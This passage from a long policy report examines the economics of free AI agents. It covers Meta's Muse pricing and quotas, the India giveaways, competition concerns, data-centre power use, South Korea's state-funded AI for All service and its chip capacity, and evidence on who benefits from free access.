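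At an assumed commission of 2%, one $200 purchase a month would earn Meta $4, enough to cover the cost of a light user at the standard price. Commissions suit an agent better than display ads do because the income arrives when the agent finishes a purchase, which is also when it has used the most compute. A user whose agent mainly sorts email or writes code would earn Meta no commission.

Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse eventually to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps. Сизов puts those apps' current earnings at a few hundred dollars per user a year. Even $200 a year would pay for about 68 million tokens a month, over five times what the light user consumes. But the forecast comes from a company with a product to promote, and Meta has yet to show that merchants will pay on that scale.

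Meta's two price lists show roughly what it will give up for customers' data. For an agent's mix of tokens, customers who share their data pay about one twenty-seventh of the standard price, saving 24 cents per million tokens. This saving is not a reliable measure of what the data is worth to Meta, since many of these customers might never have paid the full price. Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) objects that such pricing reserves privacy for people who pay more. Nugraha quotes some developers who liked the openness of the offer and others who pointed out that some companies hosting DeepSeek's models charge as little or less without keeping any data.

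Free Muse users also supply data, because Meta can use their queries unless they opt out. The company promises to keep conversations away from its advertising systems. In *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026), Constantin points out that this promise is a policy Meta could change until it releases a planned version of Muse whose contents Meta cannot see.

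Meta is also spending heavily to win users. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that promoting Muse took up 39% of Meta's advertising budget in the first weeks of October, up from 23% in September (EconoTimes, *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads*, 2026). Meta's existing businesses pay for both the advertising and the inference until Muse earns enough to cover them.

### Giveaways and bundles

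India has had the largest giveaways. OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go, a low-priced plan that normally cost 399 rupees a month, to people who signed up during a promotion that began on 4 November 2025. Google and Reliance Jio, India's largest mobile operator, offered 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan, which includes its Gemini models, to customers with eligible 5G plans. The companies valued that offer at 35,100 rupees per person. Google had also offered Indian students a free year of the plan.

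When an AI company bundles its service with a mobile plan, the operator gives customers a reason to choose or keep a more expensive plan, and the AI company reaches millions of people at once through an existing billing relationship. Each offer is a bet on *s*, the share of users who later pay. On the original terms, the first free one-year subscriptions to ChatGPT Go ended in November 2026. At 399 rupees a month, each user who stays brings in 4,788 rupees a year, which has to cover the cost of serving both that user and the many who leave.

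OpenAI's programme for academics is smaller but more generous. It offers 100,000 researchers free access through 2027, beginning with 10,000 in summer 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*). Participants receive GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, OpenAI's top model at the time, and can each invite up to four collaborators. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on their data.

In the same week, OpenAI described how it had cut the number of tokens its agents use and the cost of running them, partly by having a model improve the company's own code. Constantin argues that the giveaway and the savings are part of one strategy, because cheaper inference makes free access affordable. That is plausible, but the fixed number of places also limits the expense. At $100 a month, the starting price of OpenAI's Pro plan, 100,000 places would have a retail value of $120 million a year,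 about 0.3% of the company's projected revenue. Supplying them could cost less than that, or more if researchers use their agents intensively.

### How companies limit free use

A quota caps *n* × *t*, the total work a user can ask for. Muse counts tokens by the week, and an in-app meter warns users before they have to pay for further use, according to tbreak. Meta AI, the company's chatbot, has a daily limit instead. Users who reach it can wait for the allowance to refresh or buy a plan, according to Meta's help pages. Because one task can use a hundred times as many tokens as another, a token quota protects the company better than a limit on tasks would, but it is harder for users to plan around.

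A weaker model lowers *p*. Сизов reports that Meta intends to charge for its most advanced models as well as for extra tokens. Providers can also reserve particular functions for subscribers. For example, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Muse's telephone calls to US businesses require a plan that starts at $20 a month. *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites TechCrunch's finding that many businesses hang up on AI callers, so even the paid feature may often fail.

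Waiting lists limit how many people can use an agent. Muse has expanded to Canada, Japan and Singapore since its US launch, but people in India have to join a waiting list. Some got access earlier by using software that disguised their location, but this breaks Meta's terms and they could lose their linked Meta account.

Rate limits ration access by spreading a user's work over more time. In August, Meta allowed 100 requests a minute on Muse Code's cheap data-sharing tier, compared with 3,000 on the standard tier. The token limits were much closer, at three million and four million. Nugraha observes that this affects agents that make many small calls at once, though a person reading chat replies would not notice it.

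The company can also withdraw or change the offer. One developer quoted by Nugraha lost access to the data-sharing tier without warning in the middle of a project, and the stated reason was "policy violations". Another found that Meta had added a condition to free credits it had already given out, which let it use customers' content to improve its products. Sudden withdrawal can harm someone who relies on an agent more than a low quota would, because they can plan around a quota.

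### The main free tiers in late 2026

Free chatbots are common, but free agents are not. The entries for coding agents below come from Nugraha's comparison in August 2026.

| Service | What is free | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | An agent with its own cloud computer and browser, able to shop and book | 100 million tokens a week; no phone calls |
| Meta AI | Chatbot, with some image and video generation | A daily limit; less use of its more advanced reasoning mode |
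| ChatGPT | Chatbot with advertising | The command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, requires the $20 Plus plan |
| Claude | Chatbot | Claude Code requires a paid plan |
| Gemini CLI | Google's command-line coding agent | 60 requests a minute and 1,000 a day |
| Grok Build | A free tier of xAI's coding agent | Paid use stops by default when prepaid credit runs out |

These limits are hard to compare because tasks use different numbers of model calls. A thousand requests a day would cover 50 errands at 20 calls each, but fewer than four long projects at 262 calls each, the average in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Muse's free tier is unusually generous for a general agent, and Samiadjie quotes a user who could find no rival offering a hosted agent with real browsing for free. Muse also had the most to gain from being generous at launch, because it was entering a market where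 ChatGPT already had more than a billion weekly users.

### Do giveaways shut out rivals?

The adviser Mark Neely argues in *Meta free-agent economics* (2026) that an agent funded by advertisers and merchants "will undercut a subscription every time". Meta already has the advertisers, the merchants and the apps that people open every day, so it can give away an agent that a smaller company has to charge for.

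Meta's prices support part of this complaint. A startup that built a rival agent on Muse Spark and matched the free allowance would pay Meta up to $106 a month per user at the standard price. The cheaper tier would cut that to about $4, but the startup would have to give its customers' data to Meta, its competitor. An Indian company selling a 399-rupee assistant had a different problem in 2025, because two of the world's strongest AI companies were offering theirs for free.

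The usual reply is that prices are falling, so rivals can afford to offer free access too. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 below comparable models. In August, OpenAI's Luna was cheaper still, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Startups can also rent open-weight models from many hosts. Neely wrote in September that subscription companies lacked the advertising business to fund a free agent, but OpenAI's ad revenue had already reached $1 billion a year and has since grown.

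This reply addresses the complaint about compute but not the one about reaching customers. Cheaper tokens lower every company's costs, but they don't give a startup a billion existing users or a share of Meta's advertising budget. Nor do they save people who have already connected their accounts to one agent from having to do it again to switch. As long as people can't easily move their data and settings, a temporary giveaway can have a lasting effect.

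The complaint would still be hard to win in a US court. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Brooke Group*, a company alleging predatory pricing has to prove that its rival charged less than cost and had a reasonable prospect of recovering the losses later. The first point could be hard to prove even when users pay nothing, because a $4 commission on a user who costs $2.95 would make the free agent profitable from the start. Muse has been available for only three months, which is too short to show whether it is driving competitors out of the market. The India offers may provide better evidence once the free plans expire, by showing whether local companies can win back customers.

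### Power, grids and neighbours

Some of the costs fall on people outside the company. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, about double today's level. It expects AI facilities to account for around three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency also warns that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and that some will never open.

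A large data centre may need new power lines and substations. Depending on how regulators set rates, the utility can charge part of that expense to its other customers, including people who have never used an agent. People living nearby may also have to put up with noise, heavy water use and exhaust from on-site generators.

On 3 November 2026, US voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Campaigners had put these measures on the ballot in places where data centres were already controversial,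 so the results are a poor guide to national opinion, but they show that companies can't count on local consent to build the capacity that free services need.

The share of this burden that comes from free use is unknown, because the same buildings also train models, serve paying businesses and run software unrelated to AI. A rough calculation suggests that free chat is a small part of it. If a billion people each sent ten queries a day at 0.34 watt-hours per query, OpenAI's figure for an average ChatGPT query, they would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours a year. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), so this would be roughly 0.3% of the total.

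Agents could change this. If each coding task used 0.83 kilowatt-hours, as Luo and colleagues measured, ten million people running ten tasks a month would use about one terawatt-hour a year. A billion people would use about 100 terawatt-hours, a fifth of what all data centres used in 2025. Busy commercial servers should use less energy per task than the test server, although larger models could use more. To replace these guesses with a fair estimate of free users' share, companies would have to publish how much electricity they use for free users, paying customers and training.

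## Public provision: South Korea's AI for All and smaller schemes

The South Korean government is funding AI for All partly because companies can change their free services at will. *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026), an article on the government's official website, reports that foreign AI services have been criticized for strict limits on free use and for sudden changes such as higher fees. The science ministry hopes that AI for All will make residents less reliant on those services and narrow the digital divide.

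According to *Can AI be a public utility?* (Han, 2026), officials also regard using AI as a basic skill, comparable to arithmetic or Hangeul, the Korean alphabet, and warn that unequal access could widen economic and social divides. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, said in July that AI should count as a basic right and not a luxury (Bahk, 2026, *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*). President Lee Jae Myung also cites national security. On 1 December he told ministers, "Our data should be managed by us, utilised by us" (AsiaOne, 2026, *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*).

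These aims can conflict. Someone who only wants the most capable assistant might do better with a voucher for a foreign one, but that would not help Korean developers. Pranab Baruah, a policy expert quoted by Han, calls the programme "essentially an industrial policy", and the rules for operators support that reading.

### Operators and models

The ministry invited bids in July and on 28 August chose the groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao from six applicants. It kept the scores and rankings private at the applicants' request, Nam reports, so outsiders can't judge how strong the winning bids were. Stan (2026) reports in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* that the programme runs through 2030.

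According to Han, Korean models must account for at least half of each service's model use, and models from other Korean companies for at least another 30%, which leaves at most 20% for foreign models. *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) describes the first quota as half of the models a service uses. That rule would be weaker, because an operator could list several Korean models and send them little traffic. Both accounts include the 30% quota, which guarantees smaller developers some business from the large operators.

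SK Telecom will mainly use A.X K2, a 688-billion-parameter model it built under a separate state project to develop Korean models. It will add models from LG and two smaller developers, Upstage and Motif. KT will rely on its own Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 and Kakao on its Kanana models, and both will also use models from other companies. The groups also include banks, card companies, a hospital, shopping sites and a property platform, whose services the agents could use.

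Naver, the country's largest mobile platform operator, considered joining but stayed out. It already offers free AI services and has its own model. Nam reports that the company apparently worried about the tight schedule and the requirement to use other companies' models, and expected too little return on the investment.

### What each service will do

The three services will share the brand AI for All but keep their own names (김, 2026, *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*). Most of the planned tasks below come from *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026).

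| Operator | Service | How people reach it | Planned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.dot All (에이닷올) | A phone call or text message, with no app to install | Issue 83 kinds of official certificate, book hospital visits, phone shops and public offices for the user |
| KT | Ieum Cube (이음큐브) | Apps, the web portal Daum and television | Compare products, search for clothes and homes, alert people to public benefits they can claim |
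| Kakao | TokTok Baksa (톡톡박사) | A chat in the messenger KakaoTalk | Search, apply for public services, shop, book and pay |

SK Telecom's design may do the most for people who have little access now, because an older person who finds apps difficult can still call a number and ask for a certificate. Kakao builds on an app that people already use every day, and aims for five million monthly users in December and ten million by the end of 2027 (Nam, 2026, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*).

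Much of this will come after the launch on 15 December. At first, AI for All will give most people an unmetered chatbot and only a limited agent. 최 and 윤 report that the operators will concentrate on general chatbots this year and connect specialised agents from 2027, partly because of growing concern about agents' side effects. NIPA, the state agency that supports the IT industry, plans to add agents for booking high-speed trains and finding public benefits in 2027. KT's first version will focus on answering questions about subjects such as the weather, shares and well-known people, according to 안 (2026), in *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도*. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon has said that the launch will include some agent functions connected to government systems. But he expects the finished service only around the end of 2027, according to 송 (2026), in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료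 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*.

The public has not yet tried AI for All. A closed beta test began on 16 October with staff of the participating companies and public bodies, according to *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수* (유, 2026). On 1 December the testers were still people connected with the service. If Kakao meets its target, its service will expand from these testers to millions of users within weeks, without an open trial to show how it handles the public's requests or a sudden rise in traffic.

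### Can 512 chips support unlimited use?

The number of tokens that the state's 512 Nvidia B200 chips can produce for each person per day is

*T* = *N* × *r* × 86,400 × *u* / *P*

where *N* is the number of chips, *r* is the tokens each chip produces per second, 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, *u* is the share of capacity in use over the day, and *P* is the number of people. Nvidia's benchmark, which Nam cites in the article on feasibility, puts *r* at about 10,000 output tokens for Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. If the chips ran at that speed all day for 51 million residents, each resident would get about 8,700 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens.

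Two adjustments make this more realistic. Nam assumes that peak demand is six times the daily average. Chips that can just meet that peak are one-sixth busy on average, so *u* is about 0.17. But not everyone will use the service. The government estimates that about 23 million people in Korea use generative AI, and if all of them switched to AI for All, each would get about 3,200 tokens a day.

That is enough for chat. Nam's example user asks four questions a day and gets a 500-token reply to each, or 2,000 tokens a day. The chips could serve 23 million such users even if they ran more than a third slower than in the benchmark. But a model that reasons at length before answering can produce several thousand tokens for one question.

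Agents need far more capacity. The benchmark counts only output tokens, while agents mostly reread cached text. Meta's prices for the three kinds of token allow a rough conversion. An errand of 1.2 million tokens, in the mix that Yan and colleagues found in OpenClaw, costs as much as about 69,000 output tokens. With 3,200 output tokens a day, a person could run one such errand every three weeks.

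| Assumption | Output tokens per person per day | Days of capacity per errand |
|---|---|---|
| 51 million people, chips always busy | 8,700 | 8 |
| 23 million people, chips always busy | 19,200 | 4 |
| 23 million people, demand peaks at six times the average | 3,200 | 22 |
| The same, with twice as many chips | 6,400 | 11 |
| 15 million people, demand peaks at six times the average | 4,900 | 14 |

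The fourth row includes the operators' own chips, assuming they supply one for each of the state's. The ministry expects the operators to estimate demand and invest accordingly. KT plans to pool graphics chips with neural processing units, which are designed specifically for AI. The last row assumes that each of the three operators reaches Kakao's December target and that their users don't overlap.

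To give 23 million people one errand a day, the operators would need about 11,000 B200s to handle the daytime peak, but only about 1,850 if agents spread the work evenly over 24 hours. Delaying errands can therefore greatly reduce the number of chips needed. An agent can compare insurance policies overnight, but it can't phone a clinic then.

More efficient agents would also help. The lean browser agent described earlier needed about 35,000 tokens per task. With the same mix of tokens, that is equivalent to about 2,000 output tokens, which fits within one day's share. An agent that requests a certificate through a direct connection to a government system should need closer to 35,000 tokens than to the 1.2 million used for an errand on live web pages. The public services that the ministry emphasises therefore probably fit within the share, but open-ended shopping and research may not.

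All these figures are based on the speed of a fairly small model. A.X K2 has almost ten times as many parameters as Llama 3.3, and Nam warns that with models this large, the number of users per chip could fall sharply. The drop may be less than tenfold, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. But if the chips ran at a quarter of the benchmark speed, 23 million users would each get 800 tokens a day, not enough for two short answers. An operator can send easy questions to a smaller model, and SK Telecom has one with seven billion parameters. But small models, Nam says, may struggle with complex requests, including the links to public services that the government wants.

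A few heavy users could also take up much of the capacity. Nam expects a free service without limits may attract demanding work from people who now pay for AI. Someone who used as many tokens as Muse's free weekly allowance would take the shares of about 260 people. The operators could charge these users or slow their requests, but either would be a usage limit.

### Who will pay for it?

The state has promised money to run the service from 2027, but accounts differ on how much of the cost it will cover. Han writes that the state plans to cover nationwide operating costs, while Nam's August report says it will support part of them. The difference could be large. At Meta's standard prices, the output tokens for four short answers a day to 23 million people would cost about $70 million a year, while ten errands a month for the same people would cost about $810 million. The operators' own costs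 may be quite different, but moving from a chatbot to an agent could raise costs tenfold or more.

A further problem, according to 최 and 윤, is that the operators need a business that can keep the service free after state support ends. Advertising is one possibility, but OpenAI's ads don't yet bring in enough per user to pay for one errand a month. Ads or commissions would also be awkward in a service that carries a government brand. KT's group includes Musinsa, a fashion retailer, and Zigbang, a property platform, and its agent will help people look for clothes and homes. Users need to know whether a partner appears first because it has the best offer or because it belongs to the group.

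Two weeks before the launch, President Lee questioned whether the service should be free. Bae told the cabinet on 1 December that its main attraction was free access to quality close to that of paid services. Lee replied that people place little value on free things, according to *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까* (최, 2026). He wants users to pay something, even if they get it back, and suggested giving them coupons so that the companies have to compete. He argued that an operator with a fixed subsidy has no reason to work hard. The government is now considering vouchers and a "data dividend", a payment to people who share records of how they use the service, according to *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (이데일리, 2026).

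Lee's point about subsidies is stronger than his point about price. With a coupon, an operator earns money only when somebody chooses its service, so it has a reason to improve. A fee that the state later refunds, perhaps in the local currencies that Korean towns issue for nearby shops, leaves most people no worse off but adds paperwork. It could also deter people who can't pay in advance, who are among those the programme is most meant to reach.

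Lee wants the data dividend to reward people who use the service more, because their records help to improve the models. But a dividend that rises with use encourages people to run pointless tasks, which take up scarce chips and produce poor training data. The government could avoid this by paying for useful contributions, such as corrections to wrong answers, though it would then need a way to judge them.

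### Quality and competition

Bae says AI for All reaches 90% of the performance of paid foreign services. That may be close enough for a question about taxes, but small differences matter more for agents because one mistake can spoil a long task. Suppose an errand has 20 steps and the agent can't recover from an error. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82% of errands, while one that is right 97% of the time will finish 54%. Outsiders can't tell from an overall score of 90% how large the gap is in practice. To assess the claim, they would need success rates on the tasks the service offers, such as applying for a benefit.

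If the free service is good, it could also take customers from unsubsidized Korean companies. A startup that charges for an assistant would have to compete with three state-supported ones. Naver and Pickle, the rival to Muse described earlier, already offer Koreans alternatives. The 30% quota helps developers whose models the operators select, but not companies that build their own assistants.

Kim Yong-beom answered in July that the state would carry the early risk and step back once the market could support itself, according to *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장* (최, 2026). That exit limits how long the subsidy can distort competition, but it is hard to reconcile with calling AI a basic right, because a company will again decide what residents get for free once the state leaves. NIPA's plan to open the platform to outside agent developers would help competitors more, particularly if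 Lee's coupons were also valid for their services.

### Will anyone know whether it works?

It will be easy to count users but harder to find out whether people are better off. Haggard (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, an analysis for the Korea Economic Institute of America, argues that a government can provide access by its own decision, since it selects operators, supplies chips and opens the service. Whether people gain depends on how AI affects their work and the decisions that others make about them. Haggard writes that Korea has yet to build the capacity to evaluate how these systems affect hiring, credit and public services, even though its new AI law already regulates high-impact uses.

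If more people apply for benefits after the launch, the agents may have helped people who were missing out, or they may have flooded offices with claims that don't qualify. To tell these apart, the ministry would have to compare approval rates, errors and waiting times for applications filed with and without an agent. The effect on hiring is even harder to judge, because an agent that helps every applicant polish a CV may leave each of them with the same chance as before while giving employers more to read.

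Opening the service to everybody on one day makes such comparisons harder, since there will be no similar group without access. The ministry could still make them with the specialised agents. If it introduced the benefits agent in some regions a few months before others, it could measure the difference at little cost, but it would have to plan this before 2027.

### Schemes elsewhere

*해외 정부와 다르다"…AI G3 노린 韓, 전국민 무료 AI 내세운 까닭은* (장, 2026) contrasts Korea's plan with those of other major countries, which have focused on guiding people through public services, helping civil servants or building computing infrastructure. Some schemes do give AI or compute to particular groups, and they differ in who controls it.

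| Scheme | Who chooses the model | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| AI for All | The operators, within the state's quotas | An operator, or the state by ending its support |
| National licence for a commercial chatbot | The company, once the government has picked it | The company, or the government when the contract ends |
| Public AI Inference Utility | The nonprofit that runs it | The nonprofit, or the donors of its computing time |
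| Inference Cooperative | The members or the managers they appoint | The members, or a supplier of chips |
| US National AI Research Resource | The researcher | The programme, or Congress through the budget |
| CalCompute | Not yet settled | The state of California |

A national licence is the quickest option to set up because the service already exists. In 2025 Altman and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, discussed giving everyone in Britain ChatGPT Plus. The Guardian reported that it could have cost up to £2 billion and that Kyle had never taken the idea very seriously. That is about £29 per resident, far below the usual $20 a month, so OpenAI would have been offering a steep discount or expecting many people not to use it. Britain would have depended on one foreign supplier for a service that the whole population had come to expect, which Korea wants to avoid.

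The licences that governments did agree in 2025 were much narrower. Estonia arranged for upper-secondary students and their teachers to get ChatGPT Edu, a version for education, starting with about 20,000 students. Greece agreed to a trial of the same product in some secondary schools. OpenAI announced that the United Arab Emirates would enable ChatGPT nationwide. It did not say that anyone's subscription would be paid for, though many news outlets reported that year that everyone in the country would get ChatGPT Plus for free.

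The Public AI Inference Utility, by contrast, is a nonprofit that lets people use models built by public institutions, such as Switzerland's Apertus, and has relied on donated computing time. The models are open, so another host could run them if the nonprofit closed. But donations are a weak basis for a service with millions of users, and a chatbot on an open model is still far from an agent that can book and pay. The Inference Cooperative belongs to its members, which gives them more control and should protect them from a provider that puts outside shareholders first. They still have to share the cost of the chips.

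Public research compute serves a much smaller group. The US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers and teachers apply for time on government and donated commercial systems, and can often choose or train their own models. This gives them more freedom than any chatbot licence, but only for the approved project. California revived CalCompute in SB 53, a law on advanced AI that the governor signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing the earlier bill. A group of experts has until 1 January 2027 to propose a design, and the legislature would then have to fund it.

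## Who gains when access is free

Making an AI agent free helps people who want one and can't afford it. It does less for people who have no suitable phone, don't trust software with their bank account, or have to deal with a company whose agent is better than theirs. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) divides such differences into availability, quality and quantity. A free tier mainly improves availability.

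### What a free tier equalises

A person can only use an agent if a company offers it in their country, the law allows it and the local network can support it. They must also be able to afford it, understand its language and know how to give it a task. A free tier removes the price, and SK Telecom's telephone service removes the need to use an app. Some people will still choose not to use an agent, so people who don't use one don't always lack the opportunity.

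Quality includes the model's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools, and disposition, such as how hard it bargains. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tools to matter most for inequality. Cheaper inference may give free users a strong model while the best tools remain limited to subscribers, as phone calls are in Muse.

If the reported limits are right, Muse's $100 plan allows 30 times as many tokens a week as the free tier. Several weak agents can sometimes outperform one strong one, especially if they use different models, tools or roles, but a free user can't always make up for a weak model by running more copies of it.

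Earlier software also favoured people who could pay for it, but their own time limited how much they could do with it. Someone with two spare hours a week can do two hours of work, whether their spreadsheet is free or expensive. An agent user can hand over ten tasks and have them done while they sleep. Sharp and colleagues compare this to directing a workforce. Agents can also compete directly. When a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's, improving one agent can leave the other agent's user worse off.

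People with few alternatives may depend most on a free agent. If it gets a tax form wrong, a wealthy user can call an accountant, but someone who used the agent because they couldn't afford an accountant has to live with the mistake.

### Who uses AI now

Most figures on AI use include anyone who has tried a chatbot, so they are of little use for understanding agents. They are still useful for judging how widely free access reaches people, because the main chatbots have had free versions for years.

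Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It uses data from its own software and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. Microsoft (2026) put the world figure at 16.3% for the second half of 2025. The figure rose to 18.8% by the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The table also uses figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The Global North is roughly the richer countries.

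| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in use between richer and poorer countries as widening, which is true in percentage points. But use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the ratio between them hardly changed.

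The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimated use from unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites. By this measure, use in Singapore rose from 36% to 63% of the population during 2025. Microsoft, using a different method, put Singapore at 63.4% in early 2026. Microsoft's denominator leaves out children and older people, but the closeness of the two figures makes both methods more credible.

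AI use also varies widely within countries. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that use averages 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones, the same as the Global South average. Americans in both places can open the same free chatbots in the same language, so most of the difference must come from other factors, such as jobs, education or age. Counties with a higher share of residents aged 18 to 24 average 28.6%, compared with 20.3% elsewhere.

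Surveys of individuals show similar patterns. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT, including 58% of people under 30 and about half of people with a university degree, but only 18% of those with no more than a high school education. ChatGPT had been free for more than two years by then. These shares have probably risen since.

The gap between men and women has changed faster. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated users' sex from their first names. Among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. A free version was available throughout, so price can't explain why fewer women used ChatGPT at first.

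Figures that separate free users from paying ones are rarer. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that people with paid Claude accounts chose Opus, then Anthropic's strongest class of model, for 51% of their use in February 2026. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) found that Opus served only 10% of conversations in Claude's chat service and Cowork, its agent for office tasks. The samples differ, so these figures don't cleanly compare paid and free use, but they suggest that most conversations come from people who can't choose the best model or don't think they need it.

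Heavy use is also linked to well-paid work. In the June report, a typical conversation about a task from the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as one from the lowest-paid third. The link is loose, however. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. If the overall pattern holds for agents, an unlimited free service would give more compute to people who already earn more. An equal quota would limit this, because higher earners would reach it first.

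### Does removing the price change who uses AI?

Price is probably a minor obstacle to occasional chat, since use varies widely even among people who can all get the same chatbot for free. It matters more for heavy use. O'Malley, who runs out of tokens on ChatGPT's $20 plan, can't comfortably afford the $100 plan, which allows five times as much use.

The design of the India giveaways makes it hard to isolate the effect of free access. OpenAI's free year was open to anyone in the country, so there is no comparable group of Indians who had to pay. Advertising and better models would have attracted some new users anyway. The Jio offer went to customers with eligible 5G plans, who already had a recent phone and could afford data.

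South Korea will have a similar problem judging AI for All. AI use there rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026, the largest percentage-point increase of any economy, according to IT之家. At that pace it would pass 47% by the end of the year even without the new service, so a further rise in early 2027 would be weak evidence that the programme had worked.

Studies of what else keeps people away provide better evidence. In *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (2024), Otis, Cranney and colleagues combined 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people. Women used generative AI less than men in nearly every region, sector and occupation. The gap remained in new data from settings where people had been offered easier access. These data are older than the near-even split among ChatGPT users in mid-2025, but both suggest that price is not the main cause of the gap.

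*The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities among Workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports a survey of Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect. Many thought ChatGPT could save them a lot of time but said that their employer restricted it or that they needed training first, and a free subscription solves neither problem.

Language can be an obstacle too. Microsoft attributes part of the rapid growth in Asia in early 2026 to models' improving ability in Asian languages, with the largest changes in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. Someone who speaks only Thai may benefit more from a better Thai model than from a discount on an English one.

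Free chatbots also can't reach people without an internet connection. The UN's International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Lack of trust is a further obstacle for agents. Someone may be happy to ask a free chatbot about a bill but unwilling to let an agent pay it.

### Lessons from free computers and cheap broadband

Economists have studied the effects of earlier programmes that reduced the cost of computers and internet access. Fairlie and Robinson (2013) ran an experiment with 1,123 California schoolchildren who had no computer at home, giving half of them a free one. These children used computers more, but their grades, test scores and attendance did not improve.

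Peru distributed laptops to children in poor rural areas under the One Laptop per Child programme. Cristia and colleagues studied about 320 primary schools, some of which received the laptops. In those schools, the number of computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18, but this had no measurable effect on mathematics or language scores. The programme mostly supplied machines and gave schools little help in using them for lessons.

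Cheap broadband had better results for adults. Comcast, a US cable company, has offered low-income families internet access for about $10 a month since 2011. In *Wired and Hired*, Zuo (2021) compared eligible and ineligible people in areas with more and less Comcast coverage, and found that the offer increased employment among eligible people. Many adults already wanted to find a job, and an internet connection made it easier.

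The comparison suggests that free agents will do most for people who already have a task in mind and lack only the means to carry it out. This may understate the benefit of agents, because an agent can complete a form or make a booking itself, while a laptop gives a child something to learn with. Sharp and colleagues expect technical skill to matter less as people come to delegate complex tasks in ordinary language. But users still have to decide what to ask for and recognise a bad result.

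### Who benefits once everyone has access

Equal access can narrow or widen gaps, depending on the setting. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that gave them an AI assistant. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work.

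*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports nearly the opposite result for small businesses in Kenya. In a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs, half received a business mentor built on GPT-4 that they could consult on WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. The mentor was free and worked in a familiar app, which largely removed price and technical skill as barriers.

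On average, the mentor had no effect on revenue and profit, but businesses that had been doing well before the trial gained roughly 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the analysis, while those that had been doing badly lost about 8% to 10%. Both groups asked for advice, though an early analysis of their messages suggested that the weaker businesses asked about harder problems.

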